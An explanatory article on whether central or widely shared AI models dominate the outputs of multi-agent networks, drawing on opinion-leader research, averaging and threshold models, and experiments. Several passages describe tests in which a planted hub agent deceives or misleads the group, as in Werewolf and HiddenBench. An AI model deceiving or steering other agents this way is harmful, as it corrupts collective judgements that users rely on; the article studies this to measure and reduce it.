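# Influence concentration in networks of AI agents: do central, widely used models dominate collective outputs as opinion leaders do?

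## Opinion leaders, cascades and the ways an AI model can be central

Influence concentration is how much a few members of a group determine what the whole group says or does. Sociologists have studied it among people since the 1940s, mostly under the name of opinion leadership. AI agents now form groups too. They debate one another, hand each other work and post on shared forums, and they often run on the same few trained models. Do a few central, widely used models dominate what these groups produce, and if so, do they do it the way opinion leaders are said to sway the public?

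Suppose a company has a hundred agents that check suppliers, all reporting to one coordinating agent that reads their notes and sends back a view. A hundred other firms each run a single agent for the same job. These agents have no contact with one another, but they all run on the same model. Now suppose every agent in both groups marks the same supplier as unreliable. The company's agents adopted the coordinator's suspicion, while the firms' agents gave the same answer because they used the same model on the same facts. The two cases look alike from outside, and only an intervention can distinguish them. Cutting the links to the coordinator may lead the company's agents to disagree, but the firms' agents have no such links, so only a change of model would break their agreement.

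An agent here is a language model running in a loop, in which it reads messages or data, acts, and may write to other agents. Its underlying model is the trained model it runs on. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a fixed persona, a memory that changes as the agent works, and a "backbone model" that turns all of this into messages. A hundred agents can therefore have different personas and memories but share the same backbone model.

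In a network of AI agents, the agents are nodes and the channels between them are ties. A hub is an agent with far more ties than most others. Centrality is a score for how well placed a node is. The simplest version, degree, counts a node's ties. Others also weigh how well placed its neighbours are, so a tie to a well-placed node adds more to the score.

Exposure is what an agent sees of other agents' outputs, and realized influence is how much its own output changes because of them. Liu and colleagues draw a separate graph for each. Influence requires exposure, but much exposure has no effect, because a model can take in a limited amount of text at once and attends to that text selectively. Classical models of opinion among people mostly assumed that anyone who reads a neighbour's view also takes it into account.

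A cascade is a chain in which each adopter's choice makes later adopters more likely to choose the same. It does not need a leader. For example, in the Music Lab experiment, listeners in an online music market could follow strangers' download counts.

### Opinion leaders among people

The idea of the opinion leader came from an unexpected survey result. *His Master's Voice* (Katz, 2022) recalls the work of Katz's teacher, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, whose team repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town during a presidential campaign to learn how they made up their minds. Few voters changed their minds, and those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. The team came to suspect that these other people followed the campaign in the media more closely than the voters they influenced. This led to the two-step flow hypothesis, which holds that ideas pass from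 the media to opinion leaders, and from opinion leaders to everyone else.

This first evidence rested on people who described themselves as influential or as influenced. Katz and Lazarsfeld improved on it in a study of Decatur, Illinois, published in 1955, by reaching both parties to conversations about food, fashion, films or politics. Katz and two colleagues then studied how a new antibiotic spread among doctors in four Midwestern towns, using pharmacy records to date each doctor's first prescription. The doctors with the most ties to colleagues prescribed it earliest. Adoption accelerated after a slow start among doctors whom at least one colleague had named as a friend, but not among isolated doctors. Prescription records are much better evidence than memory, but the early adopters were also more active in hospitals and may have heard of the drug first for reasons other than their ties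 to colleagues.

*The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) concluded that several successive studies had largely corroborated the hypothesis while refining it. The refinements were substantial, by Katz's later account. People mostly swap the roles of influencer and influenced. Influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors, and influential people may lead resistance to something new as well as its adoption. Two steps are also probably too few. One study of personal recommendations, cited in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007), found that 90% of the chains had more than one step and 38% involved at least four people.

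None of this yet establishes that opinion leaders steer a society. Katz and Lazarsfeld defined them as people, such as neighbours and colleagues, who are likely to influence others "in their immediate environment". A television host with millions of viewers is not an opinion leader in this sense, because the host's influence comes through the media. Watts and Dodds gave the name "influentials hypothesis" to a much stronger claim, that public opinion as a whole depends heavily on a small group of people who each sway unusually many others. In their own simulations, large cascades came mostly from easily influenced people. The hypothesis is hard to refute because researchers have never settled how many peers a person must influence to belong to this minority. Older studies set the threshold at more than three or four people, some market research set it at fourteen, and other studies took the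 top 10% or the top 32% of scorers on a questionnaire.

### Two tests

Twitter allowed a large-scale test of it, because its records showed who followed whom and the link shortener bit.ly gave each shared web address a traceable tag. In *Everyone's an Influencer*, Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011) tracked 74 million links that 1.6 million users introduced over two months of 2009. When a user posted a link that an account they followed had already posted, the researchers credited that account with the influence. They chained these credits together to measure how far each link travelled from the user who introduced it.

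Almost none of the links were reposted. The average cascade contained 1.14 users, counting the person who first posted the link, and the median contained one. A small fraction of links drew thousands of reposts, and the deepest chains reached nine generations.

The researchers then used the first month's data to predict who would start large cascades in the second. Only two of the features they tried were informative, the number of followers and how often a user's direct followers had reposted them before. Ratings of how interesting or pleasing the content was did not improve the forecast. The predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in average cascade size across groups of similar users, but only 34% of the variation for individual users. Large cascades on Twitter in 2009 tended to start with successful users who had many followers, but they were so rare that most such users did not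 start one.

Even these figures may overstate the influencers' effect. People who follow each other tend to share interests, and two of them may post the same link independently, so Bakshy and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound. They also note that counting reposts can miss some influence, because a person may read a link and be influenced by it without reposting it.

Field data of this sort also cannot show whether a well-connected person is influential because of the connections or because of whatever attracted them. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, removed this ambiguity by assigning network positions at random. They asked people in groups of forty to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In the networked groups, people answered once alone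 and then twice more, each time after seeing the average answer of their network neighbours. Each member of a decentralized group had four neighbours. The centralized groups were star-shaped, with one member connected to all thirty-nine others, who had no other connections. Control groups also answered three times but saw nobody else's estimates.

The difference between the two networks is as large as it can be. A standard measure of centralization takes each member's shortfall in ties from the best-connected member, adds up the shortfalls, and divides by the largest total possible for a group of that size:

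C = Σ(c* − cᵢ) / C_max

Here cᵢ is the number of ties member i has, and c* is the number the best-connected member has. When everyone has four ties, no one has fewer than c*, so C is 0. In the star, thirty-nine people each have thirty-eight fewer ties than the person at the center. These differences add up to 1,482, the maximum for forty people, so C is 1.

The screen looked the same in both networks, so a person at the edge of the star could not tell that the "average" they saw was one stranger's guess. Charm, reputation and argument played no part in the result. The table shows how far the group's mean estimate was from the truth, in standard deviations of people's first answers to that question.

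| Condition | Error, first answer | Error, third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups, no contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralized, four ties each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, centre's first guess pulls the mean toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre's first guess pulls the mean away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The decentralized groups improved in twelve of thirteen trials. The star networks followed the person at the centre, whether that made them more or less accurate. Choosing a better centre would not have helped, because accuracy on one kind of question hardly correlated with accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.042 and 0.029). This may not hold for AI agents, since a stronger model could well be more accurate than its neighbours across many kinds of question. A star network with such a model at its centre might do better than a decentralized group.

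Centola (2022), in *The network science of collective intelligence*, concludes from research on humans that the judgement of crowds improves most reliably when communication becomes less centralized. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that earlier studies had found both benefits and systematic bias or herding from communication, and argues that the outcome depends on how the group's first guesses are distributed.

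The centre mattered a great deal in the laboratory, while a large following on Twitter made influence only slightly more certain. The most likely explanation is that people at the edge of the star had only one source and had to give an answer, while Twitter users had many sources (the median user in the sample followed 82 accounts) and could ignore all of them. If that is right, a hub's power depends more on how few alternatives the others have than on how many ties it has. The company's coordinator would then resemble the centre of the star, and a popular agent on an open forum would resemble the much-followed Twitter user.

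### Three routes to dominance

An AI model can dominate a group's output by holding a central position in the network, by influencing other members in conversation, or by powering many of the agents. The same model may do all three, but each requires different evidence.

A coordinator can gain influence through its position in the network. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) describes the hubs of centralized networks as information brokers that can broadcast their own opinions rapidly, although relying on them can create bottlenecks and slow agreement across the whole network. To show that position causes the influence, an experimenter has to keep the agent the same and change its position, as Becker and colleagues did with people. The experimenter would place the agent at the hub in some runs and at the edge in others, then test whether the group's final answer is closer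 to that agent's first answer when it is at the hub. Agreement between a hub and its group is not enough evidence, since the hub may have adopted the group's opinion. In the star experiment, the people at the centre also revised their guesses, and their average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

An agent has pull in conversation when other agents move toward what it writes, whatever its position in the network. Its messages may contain better arguments or sound more confident, or the others may recognize the name of a respected model. Measuring pull requires a fixed network in which every agent sees every other, while the experimenter varies the models and records who moves toward whom. The design also needs a control in which agents answer again without having read anything. People in the isolated control groups of Becker and colleagues became very slightly more accurate when they revised their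 answers, and a language model may likewise change its answer just because it is asked twice. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the reputation, the experimenter can attach the same text to different names.

The shared-model effect is agreement that arises because agents run on the same or related models, without any messages passing between them. To test for it, researchers can give agents the same tasks, prevent all contact between them, and compare how often agents agree when they run on the same model and when they run on different ones. Mistakes and matters of taste are the most informative cases, because any two competent models will agree that seven times eight is fifty-six, whether or not they have a common source. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models invent the same false reference.

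Pull in conversation is the closest of these routes to what Katz and Lazarsfeld meant by opinion leadership, which was informal influence between people who talk to each other. A coordinating agent is more like a manager or an editor, whose influence comes from their position. The shared-model effect has no good counterpart in the two-step flow. It differs from a newspaper's influence because agents do not read their underlying model and cannot decide to stop believing it. A closer human comparison might be a hundred people with the same upbringing, although no two upbringings are identical and a company can replace a model overnight.

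In practice, these routes can combine. The company's hundred agents may well run on the same model as their coordinator, in which case they might have condemned the supplier without the coordinator's prompting. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), which places simulated agents with differing initial opinions in networks of varying make-up, finds that the collective outcome comes from the interaction between the network and the model's behaviour. An experiment that varies only the network and uses one model throughout can therefore measure the effect of position for that model, but the results may not hold for another.

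### Why followers and replies are not enough

Followers, views and replies are the easiest things to count in a live network of agents. A follower count shows how many agents could have seen a message, but an agent with a thousand messages waiting may read only ten. Earlier Twitter research that Bakshy and colleagues review found that, among human users, the most followed were not necessarily the ones whom others reposted or mentioned most.

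A reply is better evidence of exposure, because the message prompted it. But the reply may express disagreement, or it may come from an agent instructed to answer every post. A popular account can collect thousands of replies from such agents without changing any views. Even a reply expressing agreement is weak evidence of influence if its writer already held that opinion.

Tracing cascades does not solve this problem and may make it worse among agents. The method that Bakshy and colleagues used on Twitter credits whoever posted first, and it errs when follower and followed were already alike. Two agents running on the same model can be more alike than any two Twitter users. If fifty such agents read the same news story and post the same comment within an hour, the record will show one early post and forty-nine apparent followers. An analyst who did not know that the agents shared a model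 would report a cascade started by an opinion leader. Testing whether the early post influenced the other agents would require withholding it from a random half of them and checking whether that half wrote anything different.

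## What mathematical models predict about central nodes

Mathematical models of influence fall into two broad families. In averaging models, an opinion is a number, and each member of a group repeatedly moves toward an average of the others' opinions. In switching models, members face a yes-or-no choice and switch once enough of their neighbours have. Hubs are powerful in most averaging models, but in switching models they usually start cascades hardly larger than those started by other members. A forecast for AI agents therefore depends on which kind of model fits them better.

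### Repeated averaging

The best-known averaging model comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent starts with a number, for example its estimate of the chance that a supplier will deliver late. In every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of the numbers it can see, usually including its own. The weights never change. If p(t) is the list of all opinions after t rounds, and row i of the table T holds the weights that agent i gives to everyone, then

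p(t) = T p(t − 1)

Each row of T adds up to 1.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give two conditions that together lead all the agents to settle on the same opinion. The first is that a chain of attention leads from every agent to every other. The second is that the agents don't fall into a repeating cycle. For example, two agents that each fully adopt the other's opinion will swap opinions forever, but the cycle breaks if at least one of them gives some weight to its own opinion.

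That opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, because averaging is all that ever happens. Call agent i's weight in it sᵢ. The group reaches the same final opinion whether one starts counting at p(0) or a round later, at T p(0). Applying the weights s to either list must therefore give the same result, whatever the starting opinions were. This requires s = sT, or, for a single agent,

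sᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼ Tⱼᵢ

An agent's influence is therefore the sum of its readers' influences, each multiplied by the weight that reader gives the agent. This is a centrality score that takes the neighbours' standing into account, and Google's PageRank is based on a related one. If all ties are mutual and each agent weights its neighbours equally, an agent's influence is its degree (its number of ties) divided by the sum of all agents' degrees.

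### One hub and ten others

Suppose ten agents each give half their weight to themselves and half to a hub. The hub gives half to itself and 0.05 to each of the ten. Since all the influence adds up to 1, the ten share whatever the hub does not have, and the hub's influence satisfies

s_hub = 0.5 s_hub + 0.5 (1 − s_hub)

which gives 0.5. Each of the others has an influence of 0.05. If the hub starts at 100 and everyone else at 0, the whole group stands at 50 after one round and stays there.

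Effective sample size turns this concentration into a number of opinions. Suppose the starting errors are independent and all have the same variance σ². The group's final opinion then has an error variance of σ² Σsᵢ², while a plain average of N independent opinions would have σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives

N_eff = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

For the star, N_eff is 1 / (0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or about 3.6, so these eleven connected agents are less accurate than four independent agents whose answers are averaged. Adding more agents barely helps. If the hub splits the same half of its weight evenly among m surrounding agents, N_eff is 4m/(m + 1), which stays below 4 however large m becomes.

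Golub and Jackson work out this star for any weights. If each of the other nodes gives the hub a share a of its weight, and the hub gives them a combined share b, the hub's influence is a/(a + b), so only the ratio of a to b matters. When each node gives the hub just 1% of its weight and the hub gives 1% back in total, the hub still has half the influence, although agreement takes much longer. A hub that gives the others 90% of its weight and gets 10% from each has only a tenth of the influence. The power of a company's coordinating agent would therefore depend on how readily it revises its view compared with the agents under it.

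Giving one agent half the weight may be appropriate if it knows much more than the rest. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, give the ideal weights for independent errors: each agent's weight should be proportional to one divided by its error variance. The hub should therefore get half the weight only if its variance is a tenth of each other agent's. But the star is already more accurate than a plain average of all eleven opinions once the hub's typical error is less than about half the others'. A coordinator running on a much stronger model than its subordinates could plausibly be that accurate.

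### Which large groups find the truth

Larger crowds are usually more accurate because individual errors cancel out. Golub and Jackson ask which networks preserve this advantage when each agent's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent error. They call a growing society wise if everyone's final opinion converges to the truth as the society grows. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. The star is not wise because its hub keeps half the influence at every size.

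When ties are mutual and equally weighted, the condition is only that the best-connected agent's share of all ties approaches zero as the network grows. For example, a hub with a thousand ties does no harm in a network with a hundred million ties.

In other networks, the number of followers an agent has is a poor guide to its influence. Golub and Jackson describe a line in which each agent gives most of its weight to the one ahead of it and a little to the one behind. If the split is 90% to 10%, and the first agent gives the 90% to itself, that agent ends up with about 89% of all the influence, however long the line, even though only one other agent reads it. A pipeline in which each agent builds on the previous agent's output resembles this line, so counting followers would not identify its most influential agent.

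A small group can prevent wisdom just as a single hub can. This always happens if a group of limited size receives at least some minimum share of attention, even indirectly, from everyone outside it. Golub and Jackson also show that a society is always wise if no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives and all groups above a certain size give some attention to the rest of society at large.

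The speed at which agents agree does not show whether their consensus is accurate, even when a hundred agents reach it in two rounds. If all agents give all their weight to one agent's view, they agree at once and inherit its error. If they instead give almost all their weight to their own views and spread the rest evenly, they approach the truth very slowly.

These results assume that everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers networks in which some members start with none and adopt the opinions that reach them. Each starting opinion then gains weight from the uninformed members nearest to it, so an informed agent can become influential just because no other informed agent is close by. A network that would be wise in DeGroot's model may pool only a fraction of the available information. AI agents that get all their facts from other agents are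 like these uninformed members.

### Stubborn agents

DeGroot's agents have no lasting attachment to their first opinions. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added one in 1990. In the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), their model is

y(t + 1) = (I − Θ) W y(t) + Θ y(0)

Here y(t) is the list of opinions, W is the table of weights, I is the identity matrix, and Θ holds a stubbornness θᵢ between 0 and 1 for each agent. An agent with θ = 0 averages as DeGroot's agents do, and one with θ = 1 never moves. When every agent is at least somewhat stubborn and the network is connected, the opinions settle at

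y(∞) = V y(0), where V = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θ

Each row of V lists the weights of all the starting opinions in one agent's final opinion. The rows usually differ, so some disagreement persists. The group's average final opinion is still a weighted average of the starting opinions, so it has an effective sample size.

Stubbornness can reduce or increase a hub's influence. If all eleven agents in the star have a stubbornness of 0.2, the hub's weight in the group's average falls from 0.5 to 0.42 and N_eff rises to 4.8. But if the hub never changes its opinion and the others keep a stubbornness of 0.2, the hub's weight is 0.70 and N_eff is 2.0.

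*Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) studies how opinions spread from completely stubborn agents, such as a committed agent that repeats one opinion and never updates it. If a connected group has only one stubborn member, the others eventually adopt its opinion whatever its position in the network, but its position affects how quickly they do. In the star, a committed hub halves the gap between its opinion and the group's every round. A committed agent at the edge takes about 27 rounds to halve the gap, because the hub gives that agent only a twentieth of its weight. The discussions in Liu and colleagues' main tests lasted four or five rounds, and in that time a committed hub moves the group much further than a committed agent at the edge does.

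*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) allows a stubborn agent's anchor, which it calls a prejudice, to differ from the agent's first opinion. This fits language models well, because an AI agent's standing instructions can keep pulling it toward a position that its first message did not express.

### Choices that spread by threshold

Agents can average their estimates, but an agent that has to approve or reject a supplier must choose one or the other. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (Watts and Dodds, 2009) introduces such choices with an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In a crowd close to rioting, each person has a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before they join. If one person has a threshold of zero, another of one, another of two, and so on, the whole crowd riots. If instead nobody has a threshold of three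 and two people have a threshold of four, the riot stops at three people, although the two crowds are almost identical.

On a network, an agent watches only its neighbours and switches once the fraction of them that have switched reaches its threshold. If the threshold is 18%, an agent with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does (20%), while an agent with fifty waits for nine. A hub can reach many agents but is hard to switch, which is the main reason hubs do poorly in threshold models.

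A cascade can spread far only if the network links together enough agents that will switch after a single neighbour does. With too few ties, the cascade soon runs out of connected agents to reach, and with too many, one neighbour is too small a fraction of an agent's neighbours to make it switch. Large cascades therefore occur only at intermediate densities, a range Watts and Dodds call the cascade window.

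Watts and Dodds based their doubts about the influentials hypothesis on 2007 simulations of random networks of 10,000 people. They defined influentials as the 10% who influenced the most others. They activated one person at a time, let the cascade run its course, and repeated this on new networks. They compared cascades started by influentials with those started by average people.

When the average person influenced three others, an influential reached about six directly but started cascades barely larger than average. Almost anyone could start a large cascade within the cascade window, the range of network densities where large cascades were possible. Influentials did somewhat better at the edges of this window, but their advantage in cascade size exceeded their advantage in direct reach only in a narrow band near the density at which large cascades stopped.

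Large cascades moved mostly from one easily influenced person to another. The early adopters who passed them on were less influential than average in dense networks. In sparse networks, they were more influential than average but still well below the top 10%.

Watts and Dodds then favoured the influentials by building networks with extreme hubs, which ordinary random networks lack. In one of these, the best-connected person influenced 119 others, compared with 12 in an ordinary network with the same average number of ties. At the sparse edge of the window, the top 10% in such networks started cascades more than ten times the average size, though they directly influenced only about six times as many people as average. But cascades were smaller on average than in ordinary networks. Because the total number of ties was the same, giving more to the hubs left fewer for the easily influenced people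 through whom cascades spread.

Dividing the population into close-knit groups generally reduced the influentials' impact. In some of these networks, they started smaller cascades than average people did, because they mostly influenced other well-connected people, who were hard to persuade.

Another version replaced thresholds with a rule from epidemiology, in which each contact with an adopter carries the same chance of infection. This makes hubs the easiest people to influence. Large cascades became more common, but average people could start them too, so influentials' advantage in starting them was always smaller than their direct reach would suggest. Extreme hubs were important as very early adopters when these networks were sparse.

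Watts and Dodds considered extreme hubs mainly a theoretical possibility, since they knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than a hundred others. But a company can have one coordinator write to a thousand AI agents, so the exception that favours influentials could be more common among agents than among people. It would still require the right density of ties and agents that respond to the fraction of their neighbours who have switched.

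A group may be a better starting point for a cascade than a hub. In their 2009 chapter, Watts and Dodds modeled the effect of activating ten people at once. In networks made up of social groups, ten members of the same group could start cascades at densities where one person could not, and did so more often than ten people scattered at random. Similarly, if ten agents in a team share an underlying model and independently reach the same mistaken conclusion, together they could start a cascade that none of them could have started alone.

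### When agents use only part of what they read

Liu and colleagues build the gap between exposure and realized influence into an averaging model by limiting each agent's attention. For each reader, they score every source by multiplying the reader's exposure to it by the source's centrality in the network. They then turn the scores aᵢⱼ into shares of realized influence:

Cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ aᵢₖ^(1/β)

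β measures how widely a reader spreads attention across sources. Suppose a reader has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reader's exposure to them stays the same as β changes. At β = 1, their shares of attention equal their scores. At β = 10, the shares are nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. At β = 0.1, the top source gets more than 99%.

Liu and colleagues prove what happens at the two extremes of attention when the starting errors are independent and equally large. For narrow attention, suppose one hub is every other agent's top source, and the hub's own top source is agent A. As attention narrows, the hub and A copy each other and everyone else copies the hub. The hub and A each end up with half the influence, so N_eff approaches 2. As long as every agent gives at least half its attention to its top source, N_eff cannot exceed 8, whatever the size of the population.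 Agents with more sources need a smaller β to meet this condition, because many minor sources can together outweigh a major one.

With very wide attention and mutual ties, N_eff approaches

(Σ dᵢ)² / Σ dᵢ²

where dᵢ is agent i's number of ties. This equals the number of agents only if they all have equally many. In a star of eleven, the hub has ten ties and each of the others has one, which gives 20² / 110, or 3.6 again. Wide attention cannot repair a badly unequal network.

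Networks with milder inequality benefit from wider attention. Liu and colleagues computed N_eff for groups of twelve agents. In a network with a few strong hubs, it rose from 3.0 with narrow attention to 9.8 with wide attention. Where every agent had the same number of ties, N_eff was 12 however wide the attention was.

These calculations describe simplified agents, so Liu and colleagues also tested them against real language models on a numerical estimation task. The influence-weighted average of the starting opinions explained 74% of the variation in the models' group estimates, compared with 28% for an unweighted average. This is decent evidence that the weights reflect real differences in influence, at least for numerical estimates under controlled conditions.

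### A rule that equalizes attention

To limit the hub's power, Liu and colleagues give each source a divisor, which starts at 1. Readers divide the source's score by this number before they allocate their attention. After each round, the rule multiplies the divisor by the total attention the source received, so it rises for sources that received more than one agent's worth of attention and falls for those that received less.

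In the star, the hub receives 0.5 from each of the eleven agents, itself included, for a total of 5.5. Each of the others receives a total of 0.55. Each agent then divides the attention it gives each agent by that agent's total, and rescales. The hub now spreads its attention evenly over all eleven agents, and each of the others gives one eleventh to the hub and the rest to itself. Every agent therefore receives the same amount of attention, and N_eff is 11.

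Few networks balance after a single update, but Liu and colleagues prove that all agents have equal influence whenever the totals are exactly equal and the agents are equally stubborn. With the rule, disagreements between the star's outer agents take about seven rounds to halve instead of one. Equal influence is the wrong goal if some agents are more accurate than others. A variant of the rule can be used to target unequal weights, but only if someone knows how accurate each agent is.

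Most of the tests used groups of agents running on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In HiddenBench, each agent has a different clue to a puzzle, and the group needs to combine them. Liu and colleagues made the hub an agent that always repeated a wrong answer. In Werewolf, villagers must identify a deceptive player from alibis, and the deceiver was the hub. The table shows how often the groups were right, and its last two columns also refer to narrow attention.

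| Test | Narrow attention | Wide attention | With equalizing rule | Without the misleading hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 agents | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| HiddenBench, Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Werewolf, 6 agents | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Werewolf, 16 agents | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Debate, 8 agents | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

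The hub's influence did not weaken in larger groups. With 24 agents on HiddenBench, accuracy under narrow attention was 0.05, and the equalizing rule raised it to 0.62. The rule helped much less in large games of Werewolf. Villagers in those games saw too few alibis and were right only 16% of the time even without deception at the hub, so the deceiver's position cannot have caused most of the damage.

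When attention was already wide, equalizing lowered accuracy from 0.73 to 0.60 in the eight-agent puzzles and from 0.87 to 0.48 in the six-player games. Reading more messages did not always help either. Without a misleading hub, the accuracy of groups running on Llama fell from 0.55 with narrow attention to 0.33 with wide attention, perhaps because the model could not make good use of so many messages.

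In one of these tests, a research team had to choose a refuge after a chemical spill. Every agent knew that Maple Lodge was an official safe site, but only one knew that the road to it had washed out, and only one other knew that Cedar Station had a working radio. When a fourth agent's attention was narrow, it saw only the hub's warning about a third refuge and chose Maple Lodge, but when its attention was wide, it read all the clues and chose Cedar Station.

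The fourth agent never saw the other clues because the software that wrote its prompt had left them out. The software listed the other agents in order of their calculated influence and stopped when the list covered 90% of the total. The experiments therefore show that agents do badly when software hides most of the other agents' messages and shows them a confident source that is wrong, but they do not show that a language model given all the messages would concentrate on the hub.

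The experimenters also chose the formula that favours central sources, and this choice strongly affected the results. In the estimation task, a wrong leader at the centre caused an average error of about 42 under narrow attention. When Liu and colleagues removed centrality from the scores, the error was 5.5.

The effect was weak in debate, where agents answered multiple-choice questions and could keep their own answers. There was no effect in a simulated fishery, because the agents sustained the fish stock in every condition. Neither task required agents to combine private clues, so a hub could do less damage.

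Giving the stronger agents central positions clearly helped in one task, where agents on a network had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. Two agents ran on a 7-billion-parameter model and the rest on a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 16 agents, an average of 9.3 conflicts remained when the strong agents had the most connections and 15.1 when they had the fewest. The gap grew from 1.5 conflicts with 8 agents to 10.6 with 50. In a coding team whose members had separate goals, however, putting a strong agent at the centre helped in some repetitions and hurt in others.

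### The same failure without a hub

Removing the hub, or even every tie, does not guarantee independent opinions. The hundred firms whose agents run on the same model have no network at all, yet their agents may share mistakes. Razaq and Altafini extend the variance calculation to starting opinions with correlated errors. In the simplest case, n agents have equal weights, equal error variances σ², and the same correlation r between any two of their errors. The variance of their average is then

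σ² (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

Setting this equal to σ²/N_eff gives

N_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

At r = 0.3, a hundred agents count as about 3.3 independent ones, slightly fewer than the eleven agents in the star count as. A thousand also count as about 3.3, because N_eff can never exceed 1/r. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces a hundred agents to about nine. The actual correlation between two models' errors has to be measured.

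Networks and correlations compound each other. If a network alone would give an effective sample size of N, adding the correlation gives

N_eff = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/N)

If the agents' errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, the star network's effective number of independent opinions falls from 3.6 to 2.0. Equalizing attention would raise that number to 11 if errors were independent, but only to 2.75 at this correlation. A company worried about its coordinator could therefore redesign the whole network and gain less than one additional opinion. It would gain more from agents that make different mistakes because they run on different models or have different information.

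In principle, careful weighting can recover some of the loss when agents differ in accuracy. Razaq and Altafini show that some of the best weights may then be negative. If one agent's errors are an exaggerated copy of another's, giving the first agent a negative weight cancels some of the error they share. Choosing such weights requires knowing in detail how the errors are related, and few users of AI agents know this.

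### What the models assume about influence

All these mathematical models take the influence of one agent on another as an input. DeGroot's table T, for example, contains the weight each agent gives to every other, and the model calculates the consequences. These models cannot predict whether an agent will give more weight to a famous AI model, a confident tone or a longer message. Only experiments can test whether language models average opinions at all.

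Averaging also represents an opinion as a number and leaves out the reasons for it. In the spill puzzle, one message about the washed-out road should change everyone's mind, however few ties its author has. In DeGroot's model, the message would have only as much influence as its author's position in the network allows. If agents recognize good arguments when they read them, the model will overestimate the influence of hubs. If they mostly follow the majority, a threshold model may fit better.

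Threshold models assume that an agent responds only to the number or fraction of adopters, not to the order in which it learns of their choices. Watts and Dodds contrast them with models of information cascades, in which order is essential, and point out that the two kinds of model cannot both be right about the same situation. A language model reads its messages in a particular order, so researchers cannot simply assume that the order has no effect.

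Liu and colleagues' results on accuracy also require that who reads whom does not depend on what anyone believes. A forum that promotes posts with many votes violates this condition, because popular opinions gain more readers. Early luck can then create a hub, and a model with a fixed network cannot represent this process.

Effective sample size has a more basic limitation, because it measures how widely the group's answers scatter on the assumption that errors average out to zero. Suppose every agent believes that a factory is still open because their models' training data ended before it closed. A thousand such agents with otherwise independent errors would have an N_eff of a thousand, and they would agree very precisely on a delivery date even though the factory no longer makes the goods.

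## Experiments on network position: whether the best-connected agents steer the group

DeGroot's averaging model predicts that a group will settle on the average of its starting opinions, weighted by each member's centrality. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. The agents reached agreement, but DeGroot's model predicted the opinion they agreed on no better than a guess would.

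### Drift toward the model's own view

Twenty agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussed a topic such as bitcoin, euthanasia or remote work for 80 rounds. The researchers told each agent whether to begin for, neutral or against. They told "self-confident" agents to give their own previous message 80% of the weight and "open-minded" agents to give it 60%, with the rest split equally among the agent's neighbours. Most of the networks were random, meaning every possible tie was equally likely. A separate model scored each message from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

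In the bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the agents' scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across all 315 runs it ended at 0.083 on average, and it ended twice as high in 108 further runs where the instructions gave no percentages. The centrality-weighted forecast typically missed the final opinions by 0.32, a third of the scale. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for chance. With two categories it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

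This is weaker evidence against the influence of hubs than it looks. The starting opinions were drawn evenly from the three positions, so an average of twenty of them usually lies within 0.1 or 0.2 of the middle, even if some agents count moderately more than others. A forecast based on such an average will be wrong for any group that ends up far from the middle, whichever agents led it there. Random networks of twenty agents also have no extreme hubs.

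Which way the groups moved depended on the topic. In 150 runs on bitcoin and veganism, Yazici and colleagues gave one side a large majority at the start. Groups that began against bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the groups drifted towards support. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the model acquired these leanings in training, and they noticed similar biases in other models.

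The network did predict how quickly the agents agreed. In DeGroot's model, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is about

t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

Here λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, is roughly the share of disagreement that remains after each round. Disagreement takes 6.6 rounds to halve if 90% remains each round, and 1.9 rounds if 70% remains. Halving times in the experiments closely followed this curve. Agents in networks with more ties agreed sooner, as the theory predicts.

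A small shared bias can explain why DeGroot's model correctly predicts how fast the agents converge but not the opinion they converge on. If each agent averages opinions as in DeGroot's model, then moves 3% of the way toward the view its underlying AI model favours, the starting opinions have less than a tenth of their original weight after 80 rounds. The speed of convergence changes much less, with disagreement halving in 2.7 rounds instead of 3.1. A well-placed agent could have some effect early on, but its starting opinion would fade along with everyone else's.

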